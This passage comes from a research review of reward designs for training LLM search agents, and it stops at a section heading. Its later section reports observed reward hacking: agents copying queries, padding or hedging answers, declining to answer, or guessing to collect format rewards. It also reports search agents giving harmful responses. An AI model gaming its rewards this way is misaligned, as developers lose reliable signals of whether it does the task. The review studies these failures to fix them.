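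Liang and colleagues deal with such cases by setting every gain between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero. Without this rule, average accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.6%. They also shrink the remaining negative gains to a tenth of their size. At full size, these penalties taught the agent to avoid searching, and its searches fell to about one per rollout, compared with about 1.85 under the reduced penalties. Its accuracy was 39.1%, lower than the 40.3% it reached with no information-gain reward.

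The zero band also has a drawback. On multi-hop test questions, the average gain was 0.91 for the first search, 0.68 for the second and 0.31 for the third. Many useful third searches probably fall inside the band and receive no reward, even though a long chain of facts depends on them.

A weak model's probabilities could mislead in other ways. Suppose a page names Narathu as the king's father but does not mention his dynasty. A weak model may not recognise, as a strong one might, that this brings it closer to the answer, so the gain from an essential search would be close to zero. A weak model may also find "Pagan dynasty" more likely because the phrase appears on a page, whatever the page is about.

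The results do not show that this harms small models at the sizes tested. IG-Search's lead over AutoRefine was 3.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.5 at 3 billion, 2.1 at 7 billion and 2.3 at 14 billion. Small models may have more to learn about writing queries, so that even a noisy signal helps them.

### Whether the search was needed

*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent for deciding correctly when to search. The agent writes its reasoning as separate steps, some with a search and some without, and a program checks the two types of step differently.

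- After a step with a search, the model answers the same query from memory. If GPT-4.1 mini judges this answer equivalent to the step's conclusion, the search counts as unnecessary.
- After a step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks whether the reasoning and conclusion are correct. If they are not, the program concludes that the agent should have searched.

The reward is

$$R=0.8A+0.2F+0.4\,A\,F\,\frac{N_{\text{right}}}{N}$$

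where $A$ is 1 for a right answer, $F$ is 1 for correct format, and $N_{\text{right}}$ of the $N$ steps involved the right decision. A correct, well-formed rollout with three right decisions out of four earns 1.3. A well-formed rollout with a wrong answer earns 0.2 regardless of its decisions, so this reward cannot help the agent learn from groups in which every answer is wrong.

Wu and colleagues compared agents with and without the last term in six pairs of runs. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. Accuracy was higher with the term in every pair, by 4.8 to 11.2 points. For the 7B model trained with GRPO, it rose from 61.2% to 67.2%. The share of no-search steps that contained an error fell from 43.3% to 32.6%, and the share of unnecessary searches fell from 5.2% to 4.3%. The paper's abstract reports a much larger fall in unnecessary searches, from over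 27% to 2.3%, but the higher figure comes from an agent in an earlier study.

The gains in accuracy do not closely follow the gains in decision-making. Accuracy rose most for the 7B model trained with PPO, even though its error rate in no-search steps increased from 29.0% to 33.9%. A test on the 3B model suggests that one of the two checks is much more useful than the other.

| Steps that the reward penalises | Accuracy (%) | Errors in no-search steps (%) | Unnecessary searches (%) |
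|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| Unnecessary searches | 58.8 | 52.7 | 4.9 |
| Errors in no-search steps | 63.3 | 16.9 | 6.6 |
| Both | 64.1 | 38.1 | 4.9 |

Nearly all the improvement came from penalising errors in steps where the agent did not search. In effect, a stronger model fact-checks these steps, which may teach the agent to reason more carefully as well as to search when unsure.

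HiPRAG also does not check what a search returns. It counts a search as the right decision whenever the model could not have reached the same conclusion from memory. The search for Burmese recipes in rollout D could therefore earn the bonus.

*Search-G1* combines the need for a search with the agent's reliance on the results. Let $b$ be the estimated chance that the model can answer the question without searching, and $d$ the estimated chance that its answer would change if the retrieved documents were missing. The reward is

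$$R=\begin{cases}1+0.6\,d\,(1-b)-0.02\,c & \text{right answer after searching}\\ 1+0.5\,b & \text{right answer without searching}\\ 0.05 & \text{wrong answer}\\ -0.1 & \text{bad format}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 1 if the agent searched more than once and 0 otherwise. The product $d(1-b)$ is large only when the model needed the evidence and used it.

Suppose $b$ is 0.1 for the Burma question. Rollout A, with several searches and a $d$ of 0.9, earns 1.47. Rollout D, in which the agent looked up recipes and answered from memory, earns 1.05 if its $d$ is 0.1. If the model could answer reliably from memory and $b$ were 0.9, rollout A would earn 1.03, while a right answer with no search would earn 1.45. This reward helps avoid training the agent to look up answers it could already give, as the simple evidence bonus considered earlier would have done.

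Measuring $b$ and $d$ directly would be slow, because the model would have to answer again for every question and every rollout. The program measures them directly only on a separate set of 300 questions. The model answers these questions without search, and it also rewrites the final answers of completed rollouts with the documents removed. The program then trains two small classifiers to predict the results from the model's internal activations, and these classifiers score every rollout while the model trains.

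The removal test leaves the agent's reasoning in place, so it could miss cases where the agent had already copied the key fact from a document into its reasoning. A second version of the test, which also removed the intermediate reasoning, gave the same result on about 95% of rollouts.

Human annotators checked whether the retrieved evidence supported the agents' correct answers. They examined 180 answers from each 3B agent.

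| Agent | Fully supported (%) | Unsupported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 47.2 | 17.2 |
| Search-G1 without the reliance term | 45.0 | 18.3 |
| Search-G1 | 73.3 | 5.0 |

This is strong evidence that rewarding reliance changes how an agent uses documents. The annotators did not use the classifiers' scores, and the version without the reliance term did no better than Search-R1. Each agent's sample came from its own correct answers, so the questions differed between agents, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

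The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Search-G1's 3B agent scored 45.3% on Natural Questions, compared with 35.2% for the adapted Search-R1, but it beat the best of the other trained agents by only 1.6 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.4). On 600 shared questions, Search-G1 scored 36.0%, and an agent trained with a much simpler reward, in which GPT-5 judged whether the evidence supported the answer, scored 35.5%. These scores give full credit to correct answers with full support or no search, and half credit to correct answers with partial support.

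### Reasoning that follows from the documents

In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure what they call the faithfulness of the text an agent writes between its searches. They check whether each query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the documents, and whether the final answer appears in the reasoning just before it.

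The first tests covered published 7B agents, including Search-R1 and ReSearch, another agent trained with an answer-based reward. The agents' queries usually followed from their reasoning, but they used the retrieved documents less reliably.

| Agent and test set | Reasoning uses the documents (%) | Answer appears in the reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, Natural Questions | 68.5 | 80.8 |
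| ReSearch, Natural Questions | 70.7 | 87.7 |
| Search-R1, HotpotQA | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| ReSearch, HotpotQA | 58.6 | 91.2 |

Their training method, VERITAS, adds small rewards for the two properties in this table:

$$R=\text{EM}+0.05\,r_{\text{documents}}+0.02\,r_{\text{answer}}$$

An answer that passes both checks earns 1.07 if it is right and 0.07 if it is wrong. Xu and colleagues use PPO, so the bonuses for passing the checks stay small. GRPO would magnify them whenever all the answers in a group were right or all were wrong. A 14-billion-parameter judge model decides whether the reasoning uses the documents. It was trained on verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples.

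Xu and colleagues retrained only Search-R1 with these rewards, so there is no later result for ReSearch. The next table gives averages over seven test sets.

| Version of Search-R1 | Reasoning uses the documents (%) | Answer appears in the reasoning (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 60.8 | 80.8 | 43.1 |
| Answer and format rewards | 36.3 | 15.0 | 43.6 |
| Answer reward and $r_{\text{documents}}$ | 69.7 | 86.9 | 44.7 |
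| Answer reward and both VERITAS rewards | 69.3 | 87.0 | 44.5 |

The agent's reasoning became more faithful, and its accuracy rose slightly. Part of the rise in faithfulness, from 60.8% to 69.7%, may reflect what the judge accepts, because the same judge supplied the training reward and scored the trained agents. The agent's answers also appeared in its reasoning more often, which is more convincing because it happened even when that property earned no reward. The accuracy gain also seems fairly stable, at least on the VERITAS side, where three further runs with $r_{\text{documents}}$ scored between 44.2% and 44.6%.

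With the format reward, accuracy was almost unchanged, but the agent's written reasoning became much less informative. Xu and colleagues read some of the rollouts and found that the agent often went straight from one set of documents to the next query without discussing what it had read. It also tended to search until it reached the limit and had to answer, and the format check does not prevent either behavior.

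This result also shows a weakness in the measure, which can miss documents that the agent used without writing about them. The format-trained agent probably used many of its documents this way, since it answered 43.6% of questions correctly. A low score shows that a reader cannot follow how the agent reached its answer, but the documents may still have affected that answer. Search-G1's removal test is better for detecting such an effect because it checks whether the answer changes.

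More faithful reasoning did not always improve accuracy either. VERITAS normally adds its extra rewards after one pass through the training data. When Xu and colleagues applied $r_{\text{documents}}$ from the start, the share of reasoning that used the documents reached 76.6%, but exact match was only 43.3%. They think the early reward discouraged the agent from trying different strategies.

### Costs, moving targets and poor sources

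An obvious objection to these rewards is that they need information or computing that a plain answer reward does not.

| Method | Labels and judges | Main added computing |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRefine and SIGHT | Reference answers | A text match on the agent's notes |
| IGPO | Reference answers | One scoring of the reference answer per turn |
| IG-Search | Reference answers | Four scorings of the reference answer per search |
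| HiPRAG | Reference answers and two commercial judge models | A new answer from memory for each search, and a verdict on each step |
| Search-G1 | Reference answers | Up to 1,800 extra answers per 25 updates, and a pass through a frozen copy of the model for each rollout |
| VERITAS | Reference answers, and a larger model's verdicts to train the judge | Verdicts from a 14B judge |

The added computation can be modest. IG-Search lengthened each training step by only 6.4%, because scoring a short answer is much faster than generating a new rollout. Search-G1 adds about 11 extra answers for every 100 rollouts.

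Needing reference answers adds no burden when developers already use them for the answer reward, but it matters for open-ended tasks such as writing reports, where no single answer is correct. Liang and colleagues suggest replacing the reference with the most common answer in the group. That might work for questions the model usually gets right, but on hard questions it could reward searches that make a common wrong answer seem more likely.

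Another objection is that a score based on the model's own state changes as the model learns. *Search-G1* measured this by leaving its classifiers unchanged during training. It used AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. By update 150, the 3B model's reliance classifier had an AUC of 0.589 and its necessity classifier 0.482. Regular retraining kept the AUCs at 0.878 and 0.786, respectively.

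Retraining the classifiers solves much of the measurement problem, but it had less effect on accuracy. The agent scored 36.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA with retraining every 25 updates and 35.7% with none. More frequent retraining, every 10 updates, gave 33.3%. Much of Search-G1's accuracy may therefore come from parts of the reward that do not depend on precise estimates.

IG-Search has no classifier to retrain, but its scores are still hard to compare over time. The average gain per search rose from about 0.15 to 0.61 during training, which could come from better queries or from better reading of the same documents. At least some of the rise came from better queries, because Liang and colleagues found that a larger share of searches returned the answer with IG-Search than with AutoRefine.

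These methods deal least well with the objection that an agent can faithfully use a poor source. VERITAS checks whether the reasoning follows from the documents, not whether the documents are reliable. If a web page gives a false date and the agent repeats it, the agent can pass both faithfulness checks. The answer reward limits the damage in training because the false answer will not match the reference, but it does not discourage the agent from relying on an unreliable page that happens to be right.

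Even a reliable source can support the wrong chain of reasoning. On the Burma question, an agent that looks up the son's dynasty instead of the father's still gives the correct answer. Its notes would contain the reference answer, the documents would make that answer more likely, and removing the documents might well change the answer. The agent could therefore earn a reward for its use of evidence even though it answered a different question.

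A developer could add a judge that checks the source and its relevance, but that would bring back the costs and errors of the retrieval rewards. The experiments with SIGHT, IG-Search, HiPRAG, Search-G1 and VERITAS all used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so they give little indication of whether these agents would learn to prefer a good source to a bad one on the open web.

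## Do agents rewarded for answers learn to search well?

Jin and colleagues hold that rewarding an agent only for its answers is enough to teach it to write good queries. But the agent that Huang and colleagues trained with only an answer reward found on average just 27.5% of the evidence it needed, and none on 616 of 1,200 questions. The model may have found even less before training, so this figure alone doesn't show whether training improved its searches. Zhao and colleagues tested that more directly by comparing the queries a model wrote before and after training. They also compared four training methods using the same questions, corpus and code.

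### Right answers without the evidence

Of the 9,000 training questions, 3,321 depended on documents missing from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The agent trained on answers alone still got 1,697 of these right at least once. A group of rollouts has no effect on training if all of them are right or all are wrong, and on 831 of the 1,697 questions, all eight were right. The other 866 groups, nearly a tenth of the training set, contained both right and wrong answers, so training strengthened whatever searches happened to accompany a right answer.

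Guesses are especially likely to produce such groups. Suppose a question asks which of two magazines is a quarterly, and the model picks one at random. Eight rollouts will include both right and wrong answers more than 99% of the time. If the model reliably recalls the answer, all eight will be right and the group will have no effect. GRPO therefore gets more false signals from questions on which the model guesses than from those it reliably answers from memory.

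Zhao and colleagues call the 3,321 questions unanswerable, which is probably too strong. Another article may state the same fact as the missing one, so some of the right answers may have come from real evidence.

An agent can also earn rewards by answering from memory when the corpus is complete. In *Search-G1*, an untrained 3-billion-parameter model answered 14% of Natural Questions correctly without searching. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the term "positive conflation" for rewarding answers from memory and answers from documents equally. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether the reasoning in each rollout depended on the retrieved text. It judged that the reasoning did not depend on the text in 16.0% of rollouts from a 3B Search-R1 agent. That figure includes rollouts with wrong answers, so it isn't the share of rewards that came from memory.

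In their remedy, the model answers each query from memory in a separate context. The agent then sees that answer beside the retrieved documents, declares which source it is using, and earns a bonus if its final answer matches that source. The share of ungrounded reasoning fell to about 4%, and average exact match was 41.4%, compared with 37.2% for Search-R1. The agent also saw more information at each step, so the bonus may not explain all of the improvement.

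Agents should be less likely to answer from memory on harder questions, such as those in BrowseComp-Plus, where they seldom succeeded without the marked documents. Liu and Zhu also found that when only some agents answered a question correctly, those agents had made 14 fewer searches on average than the others, and their recall of the marked documents was 54 percentage points higher. A right answer to such a question is therefore good evidence of a successful search, but weaker agents seldom give one, which is a drawback for training.

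### What the missing documents cost

Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents to the corpus and retrained with all four methods. Search-R1 rewards only the answer, while the other three try to credit individual searches.

- GiGPO looks for moments when different rollouts have reached similar points, and compares how well the next steps turned out.
- Tree-GRPO starts new branches partway through existing rollouts, so that it can compare rollouts with the same beginning.
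- IGPO rewards each turn for making the reference answer more probable, as described earlier.

GiGPO and Tree-GRPO do not score documents. They still use the answer reward but divide the credit for it differently.

The table shows the average exact match percentage across five test sets, with the complete corpus available during every test. The middle row averages two runs, one trained with each version of the corpus.

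| Training questions | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,000, incomplete corpus | 43.7 | 44.1 | 43.7 | 42.6 |
| Only the 5,679 with all their evidence | 46.0 | 45.9 | 47.4 | 44.4 |
| All 9,000, complete corpus | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |

Dropping more than a third of the training questions improved all four methods, by 1.8 to 3.7 points. The false signals from those questions probably did harm, since removing questions that were merely useless should have made little difference. The two runs behind each middle figure differed by only 0.2 to 1.0 points, which suggests that chance does not explain the whole improvement. Restoring the questions along with their documents added another 3.5 points for Search-R1 but only 0.2 for Tree-GRPO.

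Zhao and colleagues conclude that completing the corpus matters more than choosing an algorithm. When only the training corpus is completed, the two effects are about the same size. Completing it added 2.1 to 5.8 points, while the best and worst methods were 4.9 points apart on the complete corpus. The evidence for their conclusion is much stronger when the test corpus is completed too. Search-R1 scored 36.2% when trained and tested with the incomplete corpus, and 49.5% with the complete one. Tree-GRPO gained the least, at 8.9 points.

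The missing documents also hid differences between the methods. With the incomplete corpus, all four scored within 1.1 points of one another and Search-R1 came third, but it came first with the complete corpus. Most experiments on search agents use the 2018 corpus without adding these documents, so small differences between their methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

### Accuracy in five settings

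The same researchers then compared the methods on the complete corpus, using three models and two query formats. One format is JSON, which Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model had already learned to use for tool calls. The other is Search-R1's pair of search tags. The table shows average exact match in percent.

| Model and query format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
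| Qwen3-8B, JSON | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruction-tuned, JSON | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruction-tuned, tags | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, tags | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

Answer-only training came first in three settings, third in one and last in one. It averaged 44.4% over the five, the same as GiGPO. The ranking is also sensitive to batch size. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with tags, increasing the batch size from 32 to 64 questions raised Search-R1 from 39.6% to 44.9% and moved it from third place to first.

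IGPO was close to the top with Qwen3-8B but far behind with the Qwen2.5 base model, which learned to search exactly once per question. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a weaker model's probability of giving the right answer is too noisy to serve as a reward. IG-Search, which uses a similar score, worked with models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, so model size alone can't explain the gap.

Based on these results, developers who care only about accuracy have little reason to replace a plain answer reward, but the results do not show that this reward improved the agents' searches.

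### Two models write the next query

Zhao and colleagues examined the searches directly by running the four trained versions of Qwen3-8B on 2,000 questions that were not used in training and had their supporting documents marked. At each search, they gave the untrained Qwen3-8B the same history, asked it to write the next query, and compared what the two queries retrieved.

Recall here is the share of the supporting documents that a single search returns. Overlap is the share of the returned documents that earlier searches had already found. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of searches.

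| Method | Recall, trained | Recall, untrained | Overlap, trained | Overlap, untrained | Searches per question | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 37.23 | 41.73 | 4.20 | 7.87 | 2.00 | 63.98 |
| GiGPO | 49.58 | 40.00 | 10.48 | 7.64 | 1.67 | 63.50 |
| IGPO | 43.09 | 43.62 | 40.15 | 36.02 | 3.00 | 66.08 |
| Tree-GRPO | 39.76 | 42.55 | 26.51 | 8.66 | 2.05 | 59.50 |

The agent rewarded only for its answers wrote queries with lower recall than the untrained model's. Recall also fell under Tree-GRPO and, very slightly, under IGPO. Zhao and colleagues conclude that trained search agents are "not necessarily better query writers".

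This is the most direct evidence against the view that an answer reward is enough to teach good queries, but the comparison somewhat favors the untrained model. It was explicitly asked for a query, while the trained agent had to decide for itself whether to search. The untrained model could also build on the trained agent's earlier searches. On its own, it might have searched too little or wasted its first query. The test therefore compares how well the two models write the next query, not how well they search from start to finish.

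Recall per search can also fall because an agent has become better at looking for what is missing. Suppose the first search on the Burma question finds the king and his father's dynasty, two of the three pieces of evidence. If the second search finds the same two, average recall is 67%, but the agent still lacks the family link. If the second search finds only the link, average recall drops to 50%, but the agent now has all three pieces. Search-R1's overlap fell from 7.87% to 4.20%, which fits this explanation, but the fall is small and may not explain the whole loss of recall.

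Recall per search does not predict accuracy, partly because the agents differ in how many searches they run and how much the results overlap. Multiplying recall per search by the number of searches and by the share of documents that are new gives a rough estimate of the distinct evidence found: 71% for Search-R1, 74% for GiGPO, 77% for IGPO and 60% for Tree-GRPO. IGPO also had the highest accuracy and Tree-GRPO the lowest, while Search-R1 and GiGPO had nearly the same accuracy. The estimate is rough because overlap covers all documents, including irrelevant ones.

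Accuracy can rise even if an agent finds good evidence less often. Suppose training lowers the chance of finding good evidence from 0.42 to 0.37 but raises the chance of a right answer with that evidence from 0.50 to 0.80. The chance of a right answer without it stays at 0.05. By the earlier formula, accuracy rises from 24% to 33%. The gain comes entirely from better use of the documents, but better searching could raise the answer reward by the same amount.

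### Getting more from the answer reward

GiGPO raised recall per search by almost ten points without scoring any documents. An answer reward can therefore teach a model to write better queries, at least when training compares similar steps across rollouts. The agent was still no more accurate than Search-R1, partly because it searched less. GiGPO gives more credit to steps near the end of a rollout, and Zhao and colleagues think this encouraged the agent to finish early.

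When Zhao and colleagues raised the answer-only agent's limit from four turns to 32 in both training and testing, its accuracy fell from 49.5% to 43.3%, although its searches per question rose from 1.7 to 5.4. Longer rollouts make credit assignment harder because a single score covers more decisions.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, had more success with a 32-turn limit. During training, their agent reviews its own rollout in a fresh context after it answers. If it judges the evidence incomplete, it continues searching and answers again. The reward is

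$$R=0.8^{\,n-1}\,r_{\text{final}}+0.5\,r_{\text{review}}$$

where $n$ is the number of reviews and $r_{\text{final}}$ scores the last answer. The review term is 1 if the agent ends with a right answer, −0.1 if its answer was wrong and stays wrong, and −2 if the review turns a right answer into a wrong one. The agent doesn't need the reviews after training.

The agent's document recall rose during training, even though the reward depends only on answers. Recall stayed roughly flat for AutoRefine and for ReSeek, whose agent judges its results as it goes. The new agent averaged 42.9% over ten test sets, compared with 34.2% for Search-R1 trained on the same questions. Lee and colleagues did not plot Search-R1's recall, so it is unclear how much of the rise an ordinary answer reward would have produced.

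### Training with a broken search engine

A researcher's blog post from May 2026 describes a different test of what agents learn from an answer reward. The main experiment covered 16 Qwen2.5 models, one for each combination of size (3 or 7 billion parameters), version (base or instruction-tuned), training algorithm (PPO or GRPO) and training dataset (Natural Questions or HotpotQA). Eleven models made 0.5 to 0.9 more searches per question on multi-hop questions than on single-fact ones. The other five, all 3B models, made about one search per question for both types.

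Training on HotpotQA instead of Natural Questions added roughly 0.2 searches per question on every test set, including the single-fact ones. The models seem to have learned to search more in general and, to a limited extent, to adjust to the question.

The researcher then did three training runs with 3B base models in which the search engine returned random documents. Each model started at about 1.1 searches per question and stopped searching within about 150 training steps. Jin and colleagues' 7B model also stopped searching when it was trained with random passages.

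When the search engine returned nothing, a 3B base model trained with PPO on Natural Questions went from about 1.1 to 3.2 searches per question. The instruction-tuned version reached 4.5 before its output collapsed. Other models, including those trained with GRPO, mostly stayed near one search per question.

This is probably because random documents mislead the model and lower its score, while an empty result leaves the score unchanged. An answer reward discourages searches that cause wrong answers, but it doesn't penalize useless ones. The number of searches can therefore drift up or down when the search engine returns nothing. With so few runs, it is hard to tell whether the increases were due to chance. They may have another cause, since an extra search gives the model another round of reasoning, which might help slightly.

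An agent trained this way could keep paying for a search service that returns nothing. To discourage that, a developer would have to penalize searching in the reward, as MMSearch-R1 does.

### Right answers after gibberish

The same blog post shows that an answer reward may be a poor measure of the rest of a rollout. Most of the runs eventually collapsed, and the reasoning often broke down before the test score fell. In one run, a 3B instruction-tuned model trained with GRPO on HotpotQA began filling its reasoning with fragments of computer code and many languages. When asked who Jared Kushner's father-in-law is, it wrote a few coherent sentences and a long stretch of gibberish, then answered "Donald Trump" and earned a positive reward.

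The researcher found 88 responses in that run with a correct answer and more than 30 characters from non-Latin scripts. The answers could have come from memory, from a retrieved document or from a lucky choice between two options. The run also used a format reward, which did not prevent the collapse. Exact match still measures the final answer in such cases, but a developer who watches only that score may notice the collapse too late.

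The 88 cases come from a single run, and the post doesn't give their share of all correct responses. They show that this failure can happen, but not how common it is.

### Harmful queries

An answer reward also doesn't measure whether a query is harmful. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents gave harmful responses to three sets of dangerous requests. On one set, StrongREJECT, a 7B model gave harmful responses 14.3% of the time without search and 27.3% of the time as an untrained search agent. After the agent was trained on answers to ordinary questions, the rate rose to 36.3%. The trained agent also searched more often, and many of the additional queries were unsafe.

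SafeSearch mixes ordinary questions with potentially harmful requests during training. Ordinary questions earn a reward for exact match, with a small format penalty. For the harmful requests, a judge model scores both the response and the queries. An unsafe response scores −1.5, and a safe one scores from 1 to 4 depending on how helpful it is. The score for query $t$ is

$$r_t=0.9^{\,t-1}\times\begin{cases}1 & \text{safe query}\\ -3.5 & \text{unsafe query}\end{cases}$$

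The program multiplies the query scores by 0.01 before adding them to the response score, so even an unsafe first query lowers the total score by only 0.035. PPO applies each query's score at the end of that query, which gives a more precise signal of what to change than a penalty at the end of the rollout would.

In one example, a user asks for the most effective methods of discrimination. The agent trained without query scores searches for common methods of discrimination and describes them. The SafeSearch agent searches for effective ways to combat discrimination and gives advice on that.

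The table compares the 7B agents. The first three rows show the share of harmful responses, and the last three show exact match, all in percent.

| Test set | Answer reward only | SafeSearch without query scores | SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redteaming Resistance Benchmark | 32.4 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| StrongREJECT | 36.3 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| WildTeaming | 87.3 | 23.8 | 15.6 |
| TriviaQA | 54.9 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
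| HotpotQA | 38.3 | 37.7 | 39.8 |
| Bamboogle | 38.7 | 37.3 | 40.8 |

SafeSearch cut harmful responses by more than 70% on all three sets without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. The 3B agent's harmful responses also fell by more than 70% on the first two sets, but on WildTeaming, which uses prompts designed to get around safety training, its harmful response rate fell only from 88.6% to 48.9%. The same judge model scored the agents in training and in testing, so part of the improvement may be specific to that judge's scoring.

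Most of the reduction in harm came from scoring the final response. Scoring the queries reduced harm further, partly because the agent searched less. On StrongREJECT, the 7B agent searched in 68.6% of cases with the answer reward alone, 27.9% with SafeSearch but no query scores, and 4.9% with the full method.

Simply blocking unsafe queries had much less effect. When Zhan and colleagues blocked them for the 7B agent trained on answers alone, its harmful responses on StrongREJECT fell only from 36.3% to 31.1%. The agent could still produce harmful text from memory or from the results of safe queries. The agent also doesn't learn to find good evidence from the query scores, because a safe query earns the same score whether or not it returns anything useful.

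## How rewards for searching and answering are gamed

An agent rewarded only for its answers may go on searching badly, so developers add rewards for other parts of the rollout. These can fix the problem, but the agent may also find an easy way to earn them without doing what they were meant to encourage. Researchers have observed this in several experiments. The published reward formulas also allow other exploits, but there is little or no evidence that agents have used them.

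### Copying the original query

In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite queries before they reach the search engine. The reward was the ranking score (NDCG) of the search results. When they reproduced earlier methods with similar rewards, the models often returned the original query unchanged.

Copying the original question was a safe choice because the original HotpotQA questions scored 0.663 out of 1, while the untrained model's rewrites scored 0.637. Wang and colleagues add that many retrievers were trained on these same benchmarks, so even a sensible change of wording can lower the score. One earlier prompt had also told the model to keep the query if it could not find a better one.

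To fix this, they wrote a new prompt that encouraged the model to try different wordings, and they subtracted a fixed amount from the reward whenever the rewrite was identical to the original.

| Training on HotpotQA | NDCG | Queries changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows copying | 0.671 | 50.9 |
| Prompt that encourages changes | 0.694 | 95.1 |
| Prompt that encourages changes, and a penalty of 0.02 | 0.692 | 99.8 |

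The prompt stopped most of the copying. The penalty, which the paper elsewhere gives as 0.05, stopped nearly all the rest but did not improve retrieval, perhaps because some of the original queries were already hard to beat.

GRPO may explain why the prompt mattered more than the penalty. If every rollout in a group copies the query, they all receive the same penalty and every advantage is still zero. The penalty has an effect only when some rollouts change the query. A model could also avoid the penalty by changing a single word, and this would still count as a changed query in the table.

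### Padding the answer

Agents can also game an answer reward that gives partial credit. In *MASKSEARCH*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained agents to search for words missing from Wikipedia passages and then to answer questions. The reward was split equally between format and the answer. Using a 7B model, the researchers compared three ways of scoring the answer.

The initial reward was token recall, which, unlike token F1, ignores precision. It didn't penalize extra words, so the agent learned to pad its answers with irrelevant text. Token F1 would have rewarded padding less. On the Burma question, "Pagan, Ava, Toungoo or Konbaung dynasty" has a recall of 1 but an F1 of 0.5.

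Wu and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for length:

$$R_{\text{answer}}=\text{recall}-0.2\,\min\left(\max\left(\log_2\frac{L}{8L^*},\,0\right),\,4\right)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the answer and $L^*$ is the length of the reference. The answers became much shorter, but the agent began to list possible answers instead.

The formula leaves room for this because the penalty starts only when the answer is more than eight times as long as the reference. If the reference is "Pagan dynasty", the agent can write 16 words without a penalty, enough for fifteen names followed by "dynasty". The penalty also stops growing at 0.8, so an answer of any length earns at least 0.2 if it contains all the right words.

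The version that worked best used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge, which gave each answer 1 if it agreed with the reference and 0 otherwise. On development questions, the agent trained this way scored 34.71 points higher than the agent trained on recall and 19.48 points higher than the one with the length penalty. The same judge model appears to have supplied both the reward and these scores, which probably inflates the gaps, but they are large enough to suggest a real improvement.

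### Giving no answer, or any answer

Token F1 limits padding, but the Search-R1 agents that Xu and colleagues trained with it as the reward stopped answering. Whenever an agent's score fell sharply, the share of questions it answered fell too, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable.

Their explanation is that a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn zero, so the agent can skip the effort of answering and earn no less than it would for a wrong answer. This explains why the reward did not prevent the collapse, but not what caused it. Answering still earns a higher reward on average, because some answers are right and some wrong ones get partial credit for sharing a word with the reference. Exact match also gives zero for both missing and wrong answers.

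The tie matters most on questions the agent almost never gets right. On those questions, the agent's habit of answering can drift, much as the wording of its queries can drift under a format reward. If the drift spreads to other questions, the agent earns fewer of the rewards that could teach it to answer again.

Penalties of 0.1 for not searching and 0.1 for not answering break this tie. An agent that has searched now gets 0 for a completely wrong answer and −0.1 for no answer. The table shows average test scores across the seven usual datasets.

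| Model | Training reward | Exact match (%) | Token F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 |
| 7B | Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 |
| 7B | F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 |
| 3B | F1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| 3B | Exact match | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| 3B | F1 with penalties | 32.1 | 40.0 |

The penalties stabilised training at both sizes and raised every average. Without them, the agents trained on F1 did worse than those trained on exact match, even when tested on F1.

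The trigger for the collapse is unknown. Jayadas and colleagues trained a smaller model on F1 alone with GRPO, and it did not collapse. Xu and colleagues used PPO, but the models, prompts and training questions also differed. The failure may not require F1. In another run, Xu and colleagues trained an agent on exact match with a prompt that required written reasoning. The agent first filled its output with repeated reasoning tags and later refused to answer.

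Some rewards encourage an agent not to answer. *BAPO* (2026) tested a fixed reward of 0.5 for saying "I don't know", and the 3B agent did so 53.1% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, saying "I don't know" earns more on average whenever the agent's chance of being right is below 50%. BAPO's remedy limits the reward according to the stage of training and the question. Without these limits, the share of "I don't know" replies rose from 16.8% to 35.2%, and accuracy fell from 44.8% to 37.8%.

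Rewarding every attempt can cause the opposite problem. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent with 30 billion parameters that earned a format reward whether or not its answer was right. To collect that reward, the agent learned to give an answer, even a wrong one, before it ran out of context. Its format score rose steadily while its accuracy fluctuated with no clear upward trend.

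The developers then gave a reward of 1 for a right answer in good format, 0.8 for a right answer in bad format and 0 for any wrong answer. Accuracy and format then improved together. The paper shows this contrast as training curves and does not give the weight of the original format reward, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

Xu and colleagues' fix is close to the reward that QuarkMedSearch abandoned, because subtracting 0.1 for a missing answer has the same effect on relative scores as adding 0.1 for any answer, right or wrong. The results may have differed because the tasks did. QuarkMedSearch's questions took about 27 tool calls on average, so an agent that kept searching risked running out of context and losing the format reward. Xu and colleagues' agents made about two searches per question, so they had little to gain from a hasty guess.

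### Copied plans and overlong queries

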